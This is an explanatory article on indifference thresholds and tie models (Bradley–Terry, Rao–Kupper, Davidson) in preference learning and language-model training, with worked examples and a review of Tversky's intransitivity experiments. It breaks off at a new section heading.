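# Indifference thresholds in preference learning: what changes when small reward differences count as ties

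## Why a preference model might treat two options as equal

Preference learning is a branch of statistics and machine learning that infers how good options are from comparisons between them. Someone looks at two chatbot answers, two train connections or two room temperatures and picks one. From many such picks, a statistical model estimates a reward function (economists call it a utility function), which gives better options higher numbers. Comparisons are attractive because they are easy to collect. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) observes that judgements of which answer is better are often easier to obtain than example answers written by experts.

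Most preference models assume that people are more likely to choose the option with the higher reward, however small the difference. Models with an indifference threshold, ε, instead assume that people tend to judge two options equal when their rewards differ by less than ε.

### From choices to rewards

The standard model of paired choice dates from 1952 and bears the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, each option has a positive strength p, and the first option wins with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂). Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the option's reward, turns this into

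P(first option wins) = σ(d), where d = r₁ − r₂ and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A reward difference d of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Some versions use σ(αd) instead, where the consistency parameter α sets how strongly choices follow rewards. Choices are random when α is zero and become nearly certain as it grows.

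The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction, so a reward of 7 is meaningful only relative to the rewards of the other options. Doubling every reward and halving α also leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so α and the scale of the rewards cannot be estimated separately from choices. Work on language models usually leaves α out.

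Statisticians estimate the rewards by maximum likelihood, which means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If a judge compares A with B a hundred times and picks A 75 times, the best estimate of d is the value at which σ(d) = 0.75, about 1.1. With thousands of options and few comparisons of each, a computer adjusts all the rewards together. Each recorded win adds a penalty of −log σ(d), where d is now the winner's reward minus the loser's, and training lowers the average penalty. The penalty is 2.13 when d is −2, 0.69 when d is 0, and 0.13 when d is 2. It keeps shrinking as d grows but never reaches zero, so training on a recorded win always tends to increase d. The strength of this effect is σ(−d), which is one half when the rewards are equal and shrinks as the winner's lead grows.

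### How the rewards train a language model

The older way to train a language model uses a separate reward model. Developers first fine-tune the language model on good example answers. It then writes pairs of answers to the same prompt, and people pick the better answer in each pair. The reward model, typically a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, learns from those picks by lowering the penalty above. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, minus a deduction of β times the distance its output probabilities have moved from where they started. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the deduction is needed because the reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and because without the deduction the language model can end up repeating a few high-scoring answers. OpenAI trained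 InstructGPT's reward model on 33,000 prompts, while Tülu 3, a later and fully open recipe, used about a million preference pairs. In the November 2026 edition of the book, Lambert describes this kind of training as one stage among several, alongside reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the last phase has a known solution: the best language model gives each answer its old probability times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives β·log(new probability/old probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in d, the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so d depends only on β and the language model's own probabilities. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled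 the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. Then d = 0.1 × (log 2 + log 2), about 0.14, and σ(d) is 53%. Training adjusts the language model directly to lower −log σ(d), pushing hardest on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Papers on DPO call d the reward margin. *TLRS-DPO* (November 2026) still treats this objective as the foundation of modern preference alignment.

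Both routes use the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives even odds only when two options have exactly equal rewards. If one option's reward is higher by just 0.01, the formula gives it a 50.25% chance of being preferred. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) states the converse, that if people prefer one answer to another with a probability above one half, its reward must be higher.

For one person choosing once, 50.25% is so close to a coin toss that the assumption looks harmless. Distinguishing it from 50% with ordinary statistical confidence would take about 160,000 comparisons of the same pair. The bigger problem is how training uses forced choices. The judge must name a winner even when the options seem equal, and training then pushes the two rewards apart exactly as it would after a clear win. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that some developers let raters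 answer "tie". The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't allow for that answer, but the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models extend it to include ties.

### Luce's cups of coffee

The idea that small differences might not count is older than preference learning. Utility theory in the 1950s generally took indifference to be transitive: if A is as good as B, and B is as good as C, then A is as good as C. In *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, the psychologist Luce (1956) objected that people cannot discriminate between utilities finely enough for this to hold.

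*Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki, 2010) quotes Luce's example of a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. The example uses 401 cups of coffee. The first contains one cube, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last contains five. The person will be indifferent between any cup and the next. If indifference were transitive, they would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but they prefer the first.

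Luce's remedy was to count an option as better only if its reward exceeds the other's by more than ε. If the difference is ε or less, neither option is better. An ordering that follows this rule is a semiorder. Luce presented the threshold as a "non-statistical" counterpart of the just noticeable difference, the smallest increase in a stimulus, such as a weight or a sound, that a person can detect. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* describes the usual model of choice as a mathematical idealisation that sets the just noticeable difference to zero.

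Take ε = 1 and three options with rewards A = 0, B = 0.6 and C = 1.2.

| Pair | Reward difference | Threshold rule | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | 0.6 | tie | B wins 65% of the time |
| C against B | 0.6 | tie | C wins 65% of the time |
| C against A | 1.2 | C is better | C wins 77% of the time |

A ties with B and B ties with C, but C beats A. If ties meant equal rewards, A and C would also tie. A tie means only that the two rewards are within 1 of each other.

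That weaker statement still carries a lot of information. A learning algorithm given only these three answers and the value of ε can recover the full ranking, even though the judge could not tell B from either A or C. C exceeds A by more than 1 but exceeds B by at most 1, so B must be above A. B must also be below C, because B exceeds A by at most 1.

A threshold also provides a unit for measuring differences between rewards. Without one, if choices are perfectly consistent, any change to the rewards that preserves their order fits equally well, so only the ranking is meaningful (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2024, *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*). In the tutorial's running example, a fictional subject, Alice, compares room temperatures and cannot tell apart any two whose utilities differ by 0.025 or less. She states a preference in 17 of 19 comparisons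 and reports "no noticeable difference" in the other two (15 against 19 degrees, and 19 against 21). The model fitted to these answers gives a high probability that Alice prefers 20 degrees to 18, a pair she was never asked about, but does not settle whether she can tell 13 from 18. After 40 answers, it gives a high probability that she cannot.

One can also test whether a constant threshold could have produced a set of answers. Suzuki reports a theorem by the logicians Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes that, for finitely many options, rewards with a fixed ε exist exactly when the answers meet three conditions.

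- Nothing is better than itself.
- If W beats X and Y beats Z, then W beats Z or Y beats X.
- If W beats X and X beats Y, then any further option Z either loses to W or beats Y.

The third condition holds because W and Y are more than 2ε apart, so no option can be within ε of both. If the judge makes no mistakes, answers that break any of the conditions cannot come from a single reward function with one fixed threshold.

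### A threshold is different from noise

The Bradley–Terry model uses probabilities to account for judges' mistakes, which make their choices inconsistent. This noise is easy to confuse with an indifference threshold, under which small differences don't count, because both explain why close options produce unclear results.

Asking the same question many times distinguishes a noisy judge from one with a threshold. Comparing B and A from the table, a noisy judge without a threshold prefers B about 65% of the time, while a noiseless judge with ε = 1 answers "about equal" every time. Averaging enough of the noisy judge's answers reveals even a difference of 0.01. With the noiseless judge, a difference below the threshold shows up only through comparisons with other options, as B's place between A and C did, however often the question is repeated. As α grows, a Bradley–Terry judge becomes nearly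 deterministic, but the range of reward differences that give roughly even odds shrinks towards zero, so changing α does not reproduce the effect of ε.

In practice, a threshold and noise are usually both present. *Double Threshold Digraphs* (2017) cites a well-known finding from perception research that there is a gap between the smallest difference people sometimes notice and the smallest they notice reliably. A fixed threshold without noise would not produce this gap.

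Noise can also justify a threshold. *Intransitivity and Vagueness* describes a robot that tastes coffee with a crude sensor. The sensor reading rises by one for every ten grains of sugar, and it can be off by a few grains in either direction. Two cups with the same amount of sugar may therefore produce readings that differ by one, so the robot should report cups as indistinguishable whenever their readings differ by no more than one. The robot can distinguish a reading of 11 from a reading of 10, but it ignores the difference because a difference that small is poor evidence about the sugar.

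Forced choice blurs the distinction again. If Alice must pick a temperature even when she notices no difference, some of her answers will be wrong. Benavoli and Azzimonti model this with a curve much like σ, in which the probability of a correct answer rises smoothly with the difference in utility. They note that the curve's width plays a similar role to Luce's threshold. When judges have to guess instead of answering "about equal", no one can tell from the data which answers were guesses, which is a strong reason to record ties when judges are willing to give them.

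### Many small differences can make a large one

A rule that ignores small differences can lead to large errors when it is applied repeatedly. If the series 0, 0.6, 1.2 is extended to eleven options, every neighbouring pair is still a tie at ε = 1, but the last option leads the first by 6. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the last option would beat the first 99.75% of the time.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Warren Quinn. A person wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000, and each step up adds a negligible amount of pain. Once a week, the wearer may advance the dial by one setting for $10,000, but may never turn it back. Each step looks like a good bargain, yet the wearer may eventually be in so much pain that they would gladly give up the whole fortune to return to 0. The accumulated harm is missed if each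 new setting is compared only with the previous one, rather than with setting 0. An indifference threshold is therefore much safer when options are compared with a fixed starting point.

Sums go wrong in a different way when the threshold applies to each quality of an option separately. The encyclopedia describes three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. Give the balls these rewards, again with ε = 1:

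| | Red | Green | Blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Box 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Box 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Box 1 beats box 2 because only the difference in red is large enough to notice. Box 2 beats box 3 on green in the same way, and box 3 beats box 1 on blue. The preferences run in a circle, although the three totals are identical. If the threshold applied to the totals instead, all three boxes would tie. *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015) concludes more generally that thresholds on several dimensions lead in practice to such strict cycles, while a threshold on a single utility produces only the milder pattern of the coffee cups.

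## Two statistical models of ties and how they are fitted

In the 1960s, statisticians began to combine the ideas behind Luce's threshold, which does not allow for mistakes, and the Bradley–Terry model, which does not allow for ties. According to *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), Glenn and David were the first, adding a threshold to an older model of paired choice in 1960. Rao and Kupper added one to the Bradley–Terry model in 1967. Davidson's 1970 model also allows ties, but without a threshold, and it and the Rao–Kupper model can assign quite different rewards to the same answers.

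In a small example, judges compare option A with option B 100 times. A wins 50 comparisons, B wins 20, and the judges call the other 30 ties.

### Rao and Kupper: a threshold of perception

Rao and Kupper reasoned that some judges cannot express a real preference because their "sense of perception is not sharp enough", as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) recount in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. Suppose that a judge perceives the reward difference d plus a random error, and that the chance of the error being less than any number z is σ(z). If the judge names A whenever the perceived difference is above zero, A wins with probability σ(d), which is the Bradley–Terry model. Rao and Kupper raise the bar from zero to ε. The judge names A if the perceived difference exceeds ε, names B if it falls below −ε, and otherwise declares a tie:

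P(A wins) = σ(d − ε)

P(B wins) = σ(−d − ε)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

Many papers write the model in terms of strengths p = e^r and ν = e^ε. A then wins with probability p₁/(p₁ + νp₂), B wins with probability p₂/(p₂ + νp₁), and they tie with probability (ν² − 1) × P(A wins) × P(B wins). When ε = 0, and so ν = 1, there are no ties and the model is Bradley–Terry.

In the example, A wins half the time, so σ(d − ε) = 0.5 and d = ε. B wins a fifth of the time, so σ(−d − ε) = 0.2 and d + ε = log 4, or 1.386. Both d and ε are therefore 0.693, and ν is 2.

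In this example, d happens to equal ε, the reward difference at which the better option wins exactly half of all comparisons, with the rest going to ties and to the worse option. Differences smaller than ε still affect how often each option wins. With the same threshold and a reward difference of only 0.1, A would win 36% of comparisons, B would win 31%, and 33% would be ties, so enough repetitions would still reveal the better option.

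### Davidson: the tie as a third option

Davidson started from a different idea of Luce's, the 1959 choice axiom, under which the odds between two options depend only on their own strengths, not on what else is available. Davidson applied this to ties by requiring that P(A wins)/P(B wins) = p₁/p₂ = e^d, however often judges call a tie.

That fixes the odds between the two winners but not the number of ties. Davidson's second requirement is that the tie probability be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, that is, to the square root of their product. With a tie parameter κ (papers use various letters, and some use a parameter twice as large), this means

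P(tie) = 2κ × √(P(A wins) × P(B wins)).

The three probabilities must sum to one, which gives

P(A wins) = e^(d/2) / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2κ).

The numerator is e^(−d/2) in B's formula and 2κ in the tie's. The model uses a geometric mean because rewards are the logarithms of strengths, so the geometric mean of two strengths corresponds to the average of two rewards. A tie then behaves like a third option whose reward is midway between the other two, plus a constant that sets how common ties are overall. Ties are most likely when the rewards are equal and become rarer as the rewards move apart, which Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, calls "an intuitively desirable effect".

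In the example, e^d = 50/20, so d = 0.916. The tie parameter is 30/(2 × √(50 × 20)), or 0.474.

The model can also be written as a judgement in two steps. The judge first decides whether to pick a winner or declare a tie, with odds of cosh(d/2)/κ in favour of picking a winner (cosh is the hyperbolic cosine, which is smallest at zero and grows in both directions). If there is a winner, it is A with probability σ(d), which is exactly the Bradley–Terry model. Dropping the 30 ties and fitting Bradley–Terry to the remaining 70 answers therefore also gives 0.916.

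### What the 30 ties are worth

Another common shortcut is to count each tie as half a win for each side. A then has 65 points and B has 35, which gives d = log(65/35).

| Treatment of the ties | Reward difference d | Tie parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper | 0.693 | ε = 0.693 |
| Davidson | 0.916 | κ = 0.474 |
| Drop them, then Bradley–Terry | 0.916 | none |
| Half a win each, then Bradley–Terry | 0.619 | none |

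The largest estimate is almost 50% larger than the smallest. If the judges have a threshold of perception, dropping the ties overstates the difference by about a third, because the judges named a winner only when they perceived a large difference, and those answers favour the better option more heavily than the full set of impressions does. The effect grows with the threshold. If d stays at 0.693 but ε rises to 2, A wins 21% of comparisons and B wins 6%, so the odds between them rise from 2.5 to 3.4 although neither option has changed. For this reason, Rao and Kupper's model does not satisfy Luce's axiom, but its threshold is measured in the same units as the rewards. Davidson's κ does not correspond to any particular reward difference.

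Satisfying the axiom gives Davidson's model a drawback. When there are only two options, the number of ties has no effect on d. H. A. David objected to this, and Edwards (2025), in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, illustrates the objection with chess. One player beats another 48 times and loses 24 times, with no draws, and Davidson's model makes the first player twice as strong. In a second match the first player has 32 wins, 8 losses and 32 draws, which is again 48 to 24 if a draw counts as half a win. The model now makes the first player four times as strong, although most people would probably regard 32 draws as evidence that the players are close. Rao–Kupper gives a strength ratio of about 2.5 for the second match, which is closer than Davidson's 4 but still above the 2 from the first match.

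The complaint is somewhat weaker when there are several options, because all the pairs then share one κ, and a pair that ties more often than the rest must have closer rewards. If every option meets every other equally often, the rewards in Davidson's model rank the options in the same order as a league table with two points for a win and one for a tie. Edwards considers this property perhaps essential. The ranking from the Rao–Kupper model does not always match the table.

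Edwards proposes fitting the rewards first, counting each tie as half a win, and then estimating a tie parameter with the rewards held fixed. This prevents the judges' readiness to declare ties from influencing the rewards. On the example, it gives 0.619. The procedure is reasonable for ranking chess players, but it understates reward differences if judges declare ties when a difference is too small for them to perceive. It also understates them if judges have to guess the winner of a pair they consider equal.

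Bradley considered the choice between the two models "a matter of intuitive appeal", because they give very similar results in applications. How can that be, with estimates of 0.693 and 0.916? The two numbers are on different scales. Each model reproduces the 50, 20 and 30 exactly, so a single pair can't tell them apart. Suppose instead that there is a ladder of options, and each beats the next one down 50 to 20 with 30 ties. The models predict these percentages of wins, losses and ties for the top option:

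| Opponent | Rao–Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| One step down | 50 / 20 / 30 | 50 / 20 / 30 |
| Two steps down | 67 / 11 / 22 | 65 / 10 / 25 |
| Five steps down | 94 / 2 / 4 | 90 / 1 / 9 |

At two steps, determining which model is right would take well over a thousand comparisons. At five steps, Davidson's model predicts twice as many ties as the other, so data on very unequal pairs are more useful for telling them apart. Bradley's verdict seems fair for anyone who only wants a ranking or a forecast of close contests. It is less reassuring when the reward is used in a further calculation, such as training a language model, where the deduction β was chosen for a particular scale of rewards.

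Whether to keep ties depends on the purpose. Bradley cites a 1952 result by Hemelrijk that the most powerful test of whether two options differ leaves ties out. A company predicting its market share can't leave them out, because customers with no preference will still buy something.

### Fitting the rewards and the threshold together

With real data, which cover many options, maximum likelihood estimates all the rewards and the threshold ε together. Under Rao–Kupper, each recorded win adds a penalty of −log σ(d − ε), where d is the winner's reward minus the loser's, and each recorded tie adds −log P(tie). Every win pushes the two rewards apart, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and pushes ε down, while every tie pulls the rewards together and pushes ε up.

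At the fitted values in the example, each of A's 50 wins pushes d up with a strength of 0.5, while each of B's 20 wins pushes it down with a strength of 0.8 and each of the 30 ties with a strength of 0.3. The totals are 25 upwards and 16 + 9 downwards, so d stays where it is. Under Davidson's model with κ estimated from the same pair, the ties have no net effect on the estimate of d, which depends only on A's 50 wins and B's 20.

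*MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) gives a method that fits both models. At each step, it replaces the likelihood with a simpler function that equals it at the current estimates and lies below it everywhere else. Maximizing this function therefore never makes the fit worse. For Rao–Kupper, each iteration updates the rewards with the threshold fixed, then solves a quadratic equation for ν with the rewards fixed. Hunter proves that this converges to the single best solution from any starting point if two conditions hold. First, however one divides the options into two groups, some option in each group must have beaten one in the other, since otherwise the rewards of an unbeaten group could rise without limit. Second, there must be at least one tie.

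Ties make it possible to determine the threshold because each pair then supplies two independent proportions, the share of wins for A and the share for B, and the model has two unknowns. Under Rao–Kupper, equally good options tie with probability (ν − 1)/(ν + 1), so if two options known to be equally good tie a third of the time, ν is 2 and ε is 0.693. Under Davidson's model, the probability is κ/(1 + κ).

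The consistency parameter α scales the threshold along with the rewards, so tie labels do not help estimate it, and statisticians fix it at 1. An estimated threshold ε is therefore always relative to the judges' noise. A judge with a higher ε may be less able to perceive small differences, or may just be more consistent.

The threshold can be estimated more precisely than the rewards. For the 100 comparisons in the example, the usual large-sample formulas give a standard error of about 0.11 for ε and 0.20 for d. This advantage grows in a larger data set, because every comparison helps estimate ε but only some involve any given option. These figures assume that the model is correct, which is a strong assumption.

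Some developers set the threshold by hand. Chen and colleagues, who build versions of DPO on the two models, assume that equally good answers tie half the time, which means ν = 3 (so ε = 1.10) in Rao–Kupper and κ = 1 in Davidson. Imposing those values on the example would raise Rao–Kupper's d from 0.693 to 0.90, because A needs a larger reward advantage to win 50 comparisons when the threshold is higher. Davidson's d would rise from 0.916 to 1.24. The Rao–Kupper fit would then predict 43 ties, but the example has 30. Rao and Kupper supplied a test that compares a proposed threshold with the data, and a likelihood-ratio test on the example firmly rejects ν = 3. Anyone who has tie labels can run such a test before fixing ε.

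### When the labels contain no ties

Most preference data sets record only a winner and a loser. Suppose the judges in the example had to choose every time, and A won 65 comparisons to B's 35. Can the threshold still be estimated?

Fitting the Rao–Kupper win formulas to these labels as they stand always gives a threshold estimate of ε = 0. Each recorded win has probability σ(d − ε), which falls as ε rises, whatever the rewards are. Adjusting the rewards cannot make up for this, because a positive threshold sets aside some probability for ties and the data contain none. With ε at 0, the best log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability of the recorded answers, where higher is better) is −64.7. With ε at 0.693, it is −100.9, and the fitted model predicts 28 ties. *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024), which estimates the threshold from the data, reports the same zero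 estimate for sports tournaments without ties and calls it "as expected". Zero is the right answer for a sport in which draws cannot happen, but for judges who were not allowed to say "about equal", it reflects the form they had to fill in and doesn't measure their perception.

The alternative is to model what judges do with the pairs they can't separate. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, assume that they pick either option with equal probability. Half of the tie probability then goes to each side, and

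P(A chosen) = ½σ(d − ε) + ½σ(d + ε).

This is the average of two logistic curves, one shifted to the right by ε and one to the left. It gives 65% at d = ε = 0.693, but also at d = 0.619 with ε = 0 and at d = 1.31 with ε = 2. A single pair therefore can't determine both d and ε, however many times the comparison is repeated, because it provides only one proportion.

With three or more options, forced choices can reveal a large threshold through the shape of the curve, because reward differences must add up. Moderate thresholds remain practically undetectable. Suppose A beats B 65% of the time and B beats C 65% of the time. A should then beat C 77.5% of the time without a threshold and 77.8% of the time with ε = 0.693. Telling these two predictions apart would take around 100,000 comparisons of A with C, even if the other two percentages were known perfectly. A threshold of 2 predicts 82.1%,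 and a few hundred comparisons would be enough to detect that difference.

Even this trace is ambiguous, because the same averaged curve could come from a judge who has no threshold but whose errors follow a wider, flatter distribution. An analyst can attribute the difference to ε only by assuming that errors are exactly logistic, and few people would defend so precise an assumption. Judges who guess may also favour the option they saw first, which changes the curve again. With win-or-lose labels and one reward function, the estimated threshold therefore depends mostly on the assumed noise.

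In Paris in 1821, La Bourdonnais, Cochrane and Deschapelles played 21 rounds of chess in which the first to beat both of the others took the stakes. The surviving record shows only that La Bourdonnais won 14 rounds, Cochrane 1 and Deschapelles 6. Players of that era replayed drawn games, so the record omits draws, just as forced-choice data omit ties. Edwards wanted to estimate how many draws there had been. The results alone could not supply a draw parameter, so Edwards took one from related data with fuller records. Similarly, researchers could offer the tie option on a sample of preference comparisons, estimate ε from that sample and apply it to the rest, as long as the judges treat close pairs alike in both sets.

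### Do all judges have the same threshold?

Rao and Kupper described the threshold as a property of a judge's perception, but their model gives every judge the same threshold. Davidson's κ is also a single number for the whole data set. An analyst can fit each judge separately, but this requires many comparisons. By the standard errors above, if two judges each made 100 comparisons like those in the example, their thresholds would have to differ by about 0.3 for the difference to be distinguishable from chance.

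Pooling judges with different thresholds distorts the estimated rewards, though perhaps only modestly. Suppose two judges make the same number of comparisons and agree that A's reward is 0.693 higher than B's, but one has no threshold and the other has a threshold of 1.386. A wins 50% of their pooled comparisons, B wins 22%, and 28% are ties. Fitting the Rao–Kupper model to these proportions gives 0.626 for both the reward difference d and the threshold ε, so the estimated reward difference is about a tenth too small.

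Disagreement about the rewards themselves can cause worse errors. Bradley reports an early experiment in which two tasters compared roast pork from pigs raised on three diets. One taster chose the first diet in only 1 of its 10 comparisons and each of the others in 7. The other taster chose the first diet 7 times, the second 5 and the third 3. The combined totals are 8, 12 and 10, and a test for differences between the diets is not significant. An analyst with only these totals might well conclude that the tasters were indifferent, but a test for disagreement between them is significant. Tie labels would have helped, since tasters with strong and opposite preferences rarely say "about equal".

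The chance of a tie can also depend on more than how close the two rewards are. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, examined 19,453 games from international chess tournaments between players whose ratings were at most 200 points apart. For the same rating gap, draws were more common when the two players' average rating was higher. Neither Rao–Kupper nor Davidson can reproduce this, because in both models the chance of a tie depends only on the difference between the rewards. Glickman suggests that strong players draw more because they make fewer mistakes, and attributes the limited use of the standard tie models on real results to poor fit. The proposed replacement keeps Davidson's odds of a win against a loss but lets the tie term grow with the pair's average strength, through one extra parameter that is zero in Davidson's model.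 Preference data would need a similar change if two excellent answers tie more often than two poor ones with the same reward difference.

Some draws have little to do with strength. Hankin, whose work Edwards describes, studied whether Soviet chess players agreed to draw with one another to save their energy for opponents from elsewhere. Hankin's model treats a draw as a win for an imaginary third player, the "draw monster", whose strength can depend on who is playing. Ties between Soviet players then need not make their estimated strengths more similar. Likewise, not every tie in preference data should be read as a small reward difference.

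Judges often give graded answers such as "much better" and "slightly better", which Agresti (1992) models with a series of thresholds. Rao and Kupper's model is the simplest case. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, extend Davidson's model to choices among more than two options while keeping Luce's axiom. Others have modelled ties without a threshold by giving each option a random whole-number score, so that two options can get the same score. *Modelling and analysis of rank ordered data with ties* (2022) compares one such model with Davidson's and notes that the two coincide only under certain restrictions and generally lead to different inferences.

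When some options win or lose every comparison, *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) adds a small penalty to the likelihood of either tie model so that finite estimates exist. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) places a prior distribution on Davidson's tie parameter to keep its estimate reasonable when the data contain few ties. If there are no ties, the estimate depends mostly on the prior.

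The most recent extension, *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, compares items on many features at once. It replaces the single tie parameter with one for each feature and estimates them all together. Two items can then be practically equal on one feature and clearly different on another, as the Christmas ornaments were.

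## Thresholds that pass the decision to a second objective

In the models so far, a judge who finds two options tied answers "about equal" or guesses. Someone who cares about several things can instead break the tie using the next most important one. An employer might want the more intelligent of two job applicants but distrust small differences in test scores. If the scores are within three points of each other, the employer treats the applicants as equally intelligent and hires the more experienced one.

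Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, gives an example of a rule he called a lexicographic semiorder. In a lexicographic preference, a second objective counts only when the options are equal on the first. Tversky's rule adds Luce's threshold, so the second objective also decides when the difference on the first is small. The rule can lead to cycles, even though it looks sensible. Suppose three applicants have intelligence scores of 120, 123 and 126 and six, four and two years of experience, and a three-point difference counts as a tie. The first beats the second on experience, and the second beats the third on experience. The third beats the first on intelligence, because a six-point difference is above the threshold.

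### Tversky's gambles

Tversky looked for such cycles in choices between five gambles.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw the prize as a printed number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in chance hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to ignore those differences and choose the larger prize when two gambles were adjacent in the table, but to choose the better chance of winning when the gambles were far apart.

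Eighteen Harvard undergraduates came to a preliminary session. Tversky invited back the eight who chose the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs but preferred e to a. Over five weekly sessions, each of them compared every pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. They had to choose one gamble every time, and they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

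The first participant chose the larger prize in 81% of comparisons between neighbouring gambles, 65% between gambles two steps apart, 43% at three steps and 15% at four. This person preferred a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, each at least 75% of the time, yet preferred e to a 85% of the time. Six of the eight participants had cycles in their majority choices, all in the predicted direction, and Tversky judged the cycles statistically significant for five of the six. In an interview afterwards, one participant described the rule almost exactly but doubted that it could produce intransitive choices.

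Because the eight participants were screened, their results cannot be used to estimate how common such cycles are, and Tversky did not claim otherwise. He wanted to find out whether an experimenter could produce reliable cycles at all. Another 36 students took a single session with three sets of gambles. Thirteen of them met the screening criterion on the original gambles, but only six did when Tversky doubled the steps in the chance of winning. A threshold would explain this drop, since larger steps are harder to ignore.

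In a second experiment, Tversky estimated a threshold for each of another 36 students, who chose between fictional college applicants described by their percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky told the students that ability would matter most and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. The students compared all pairs of ten applicants, whose ability scores rose in steps of three points as their other two scores fell. For each possible threshold, Tversky counted the choices of the applicant with lower ability when the difference in ability was at or below the threshold, and the choices of the one with higher ability when it was at or above the threshold. The value with the highest total was the student's estimated threshold. It was nine points for the student whose choices Tversky prints in full.

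Fifteen of the 36 students showed the expected pattern and returned about two weeks later to compare five new applicants, spaced to fit each student's estimated threshold. Their choices formed cycles in 30.7% of applicant triples. The best-fitting transitive probabilities predicted 19.9%, and the best fit under the threshold rule predicted 30.2%. The instructions came close to recommending the rule, so this experiment is weak evidence that people use it unprompted. But it extracted thresholds from forced choices, which a model with one reward function can hardly do.

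Tversky also proved that cycles can arise without a sharp threshold. In his general model, a person takes the difference between two options on each quality, transforms it with some increasing function, and adds up the results. If the functions are straight lines, this is the same as giving each option a total reward. The threshold rule is an extreme case in which a function is flat near zero. He proved that, with three or more qualities, the preferences are transitive only if every function is a straight line. Giving small differences on one quality less than their proportional weight is therefore enough to create a cycle somewhere among the possible options, although an experimenter who doesn't know the functions may never find it.

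### Were the cycles real?

Later researchers disputed Tversky's statistics. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, report that Iverson and Falmagne corrected the significance test in 1985 and found only one significant violation among the eight participants. Regenwetter et al. also argue that majority cycles can occur without intransitive preferences.

Their example is an academic adviser who always meets a student at whichever of two places is closer to that day's classroom. From nearest to farthest, the places are A, B, C on Mondays; B, C, A on Wednesdays; and C, A, B on Fridays. Over many weeks, the adviser chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. These totals form a cycle even though each day's ranking is transitive.

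Shifting rankings cannot explain everything, because they imply that

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

For gambles a, c and e, the first participant's figures give 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15, which is too high. But with 20 comparisons per pair, an excess this large could easily arise by chance. Testing all such inequalities together, Regenwetter and colleagues found a clear violation for one of Tversky's eight participants and a borderline one for another. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened people, and only one significantly violated the inequalities. They also criticise forcing participants to choose, because someone who is indifferent between two gambles will choose each about half the time, and random variation around one half easily creates majority cycles.

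The most detailed reanalysis is more favourable to Tversky. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, combined the original data with four replications, for a total of 116 people. Using more accurate methods than Iverson and Falmagne, they rejected transitive majority preferences for three of Tversky's eight participants. Across the five studies, a model that allows cycles was best supported for 41 people (35%). The true share among all 116 may be a little higher, because two of the studies screened out 26 people and never tested them further.

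Ranyard and colleagues also asked whether people switch at a threshold or trade the two qualities off gradually. In their threshold model, the probability of choosing the larger prize jumps from one constant value to another at some distance between the gambles. In the gradual model, the log-odds of that choice change linearly with distance. The gradual model fitted better for 31 of the 41 people and the threshold model for four, while neither was clearly better for the other six. The first participant's steady decline from 81% to 15% also looks gradual.

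Outside these specially constructed gambles, the rule seems to be rare. Birnbaum (2010) tested the whole family of lexicographic semiorders on choices between gambles and found few people whose answers were compatible with any of them. Together, the studies make it likely that some people produce real cycles when the options are designed to elicit them, but they give little support to a sharp, noiseless threshold as a general account of choice.

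### How LORI hands over the decision

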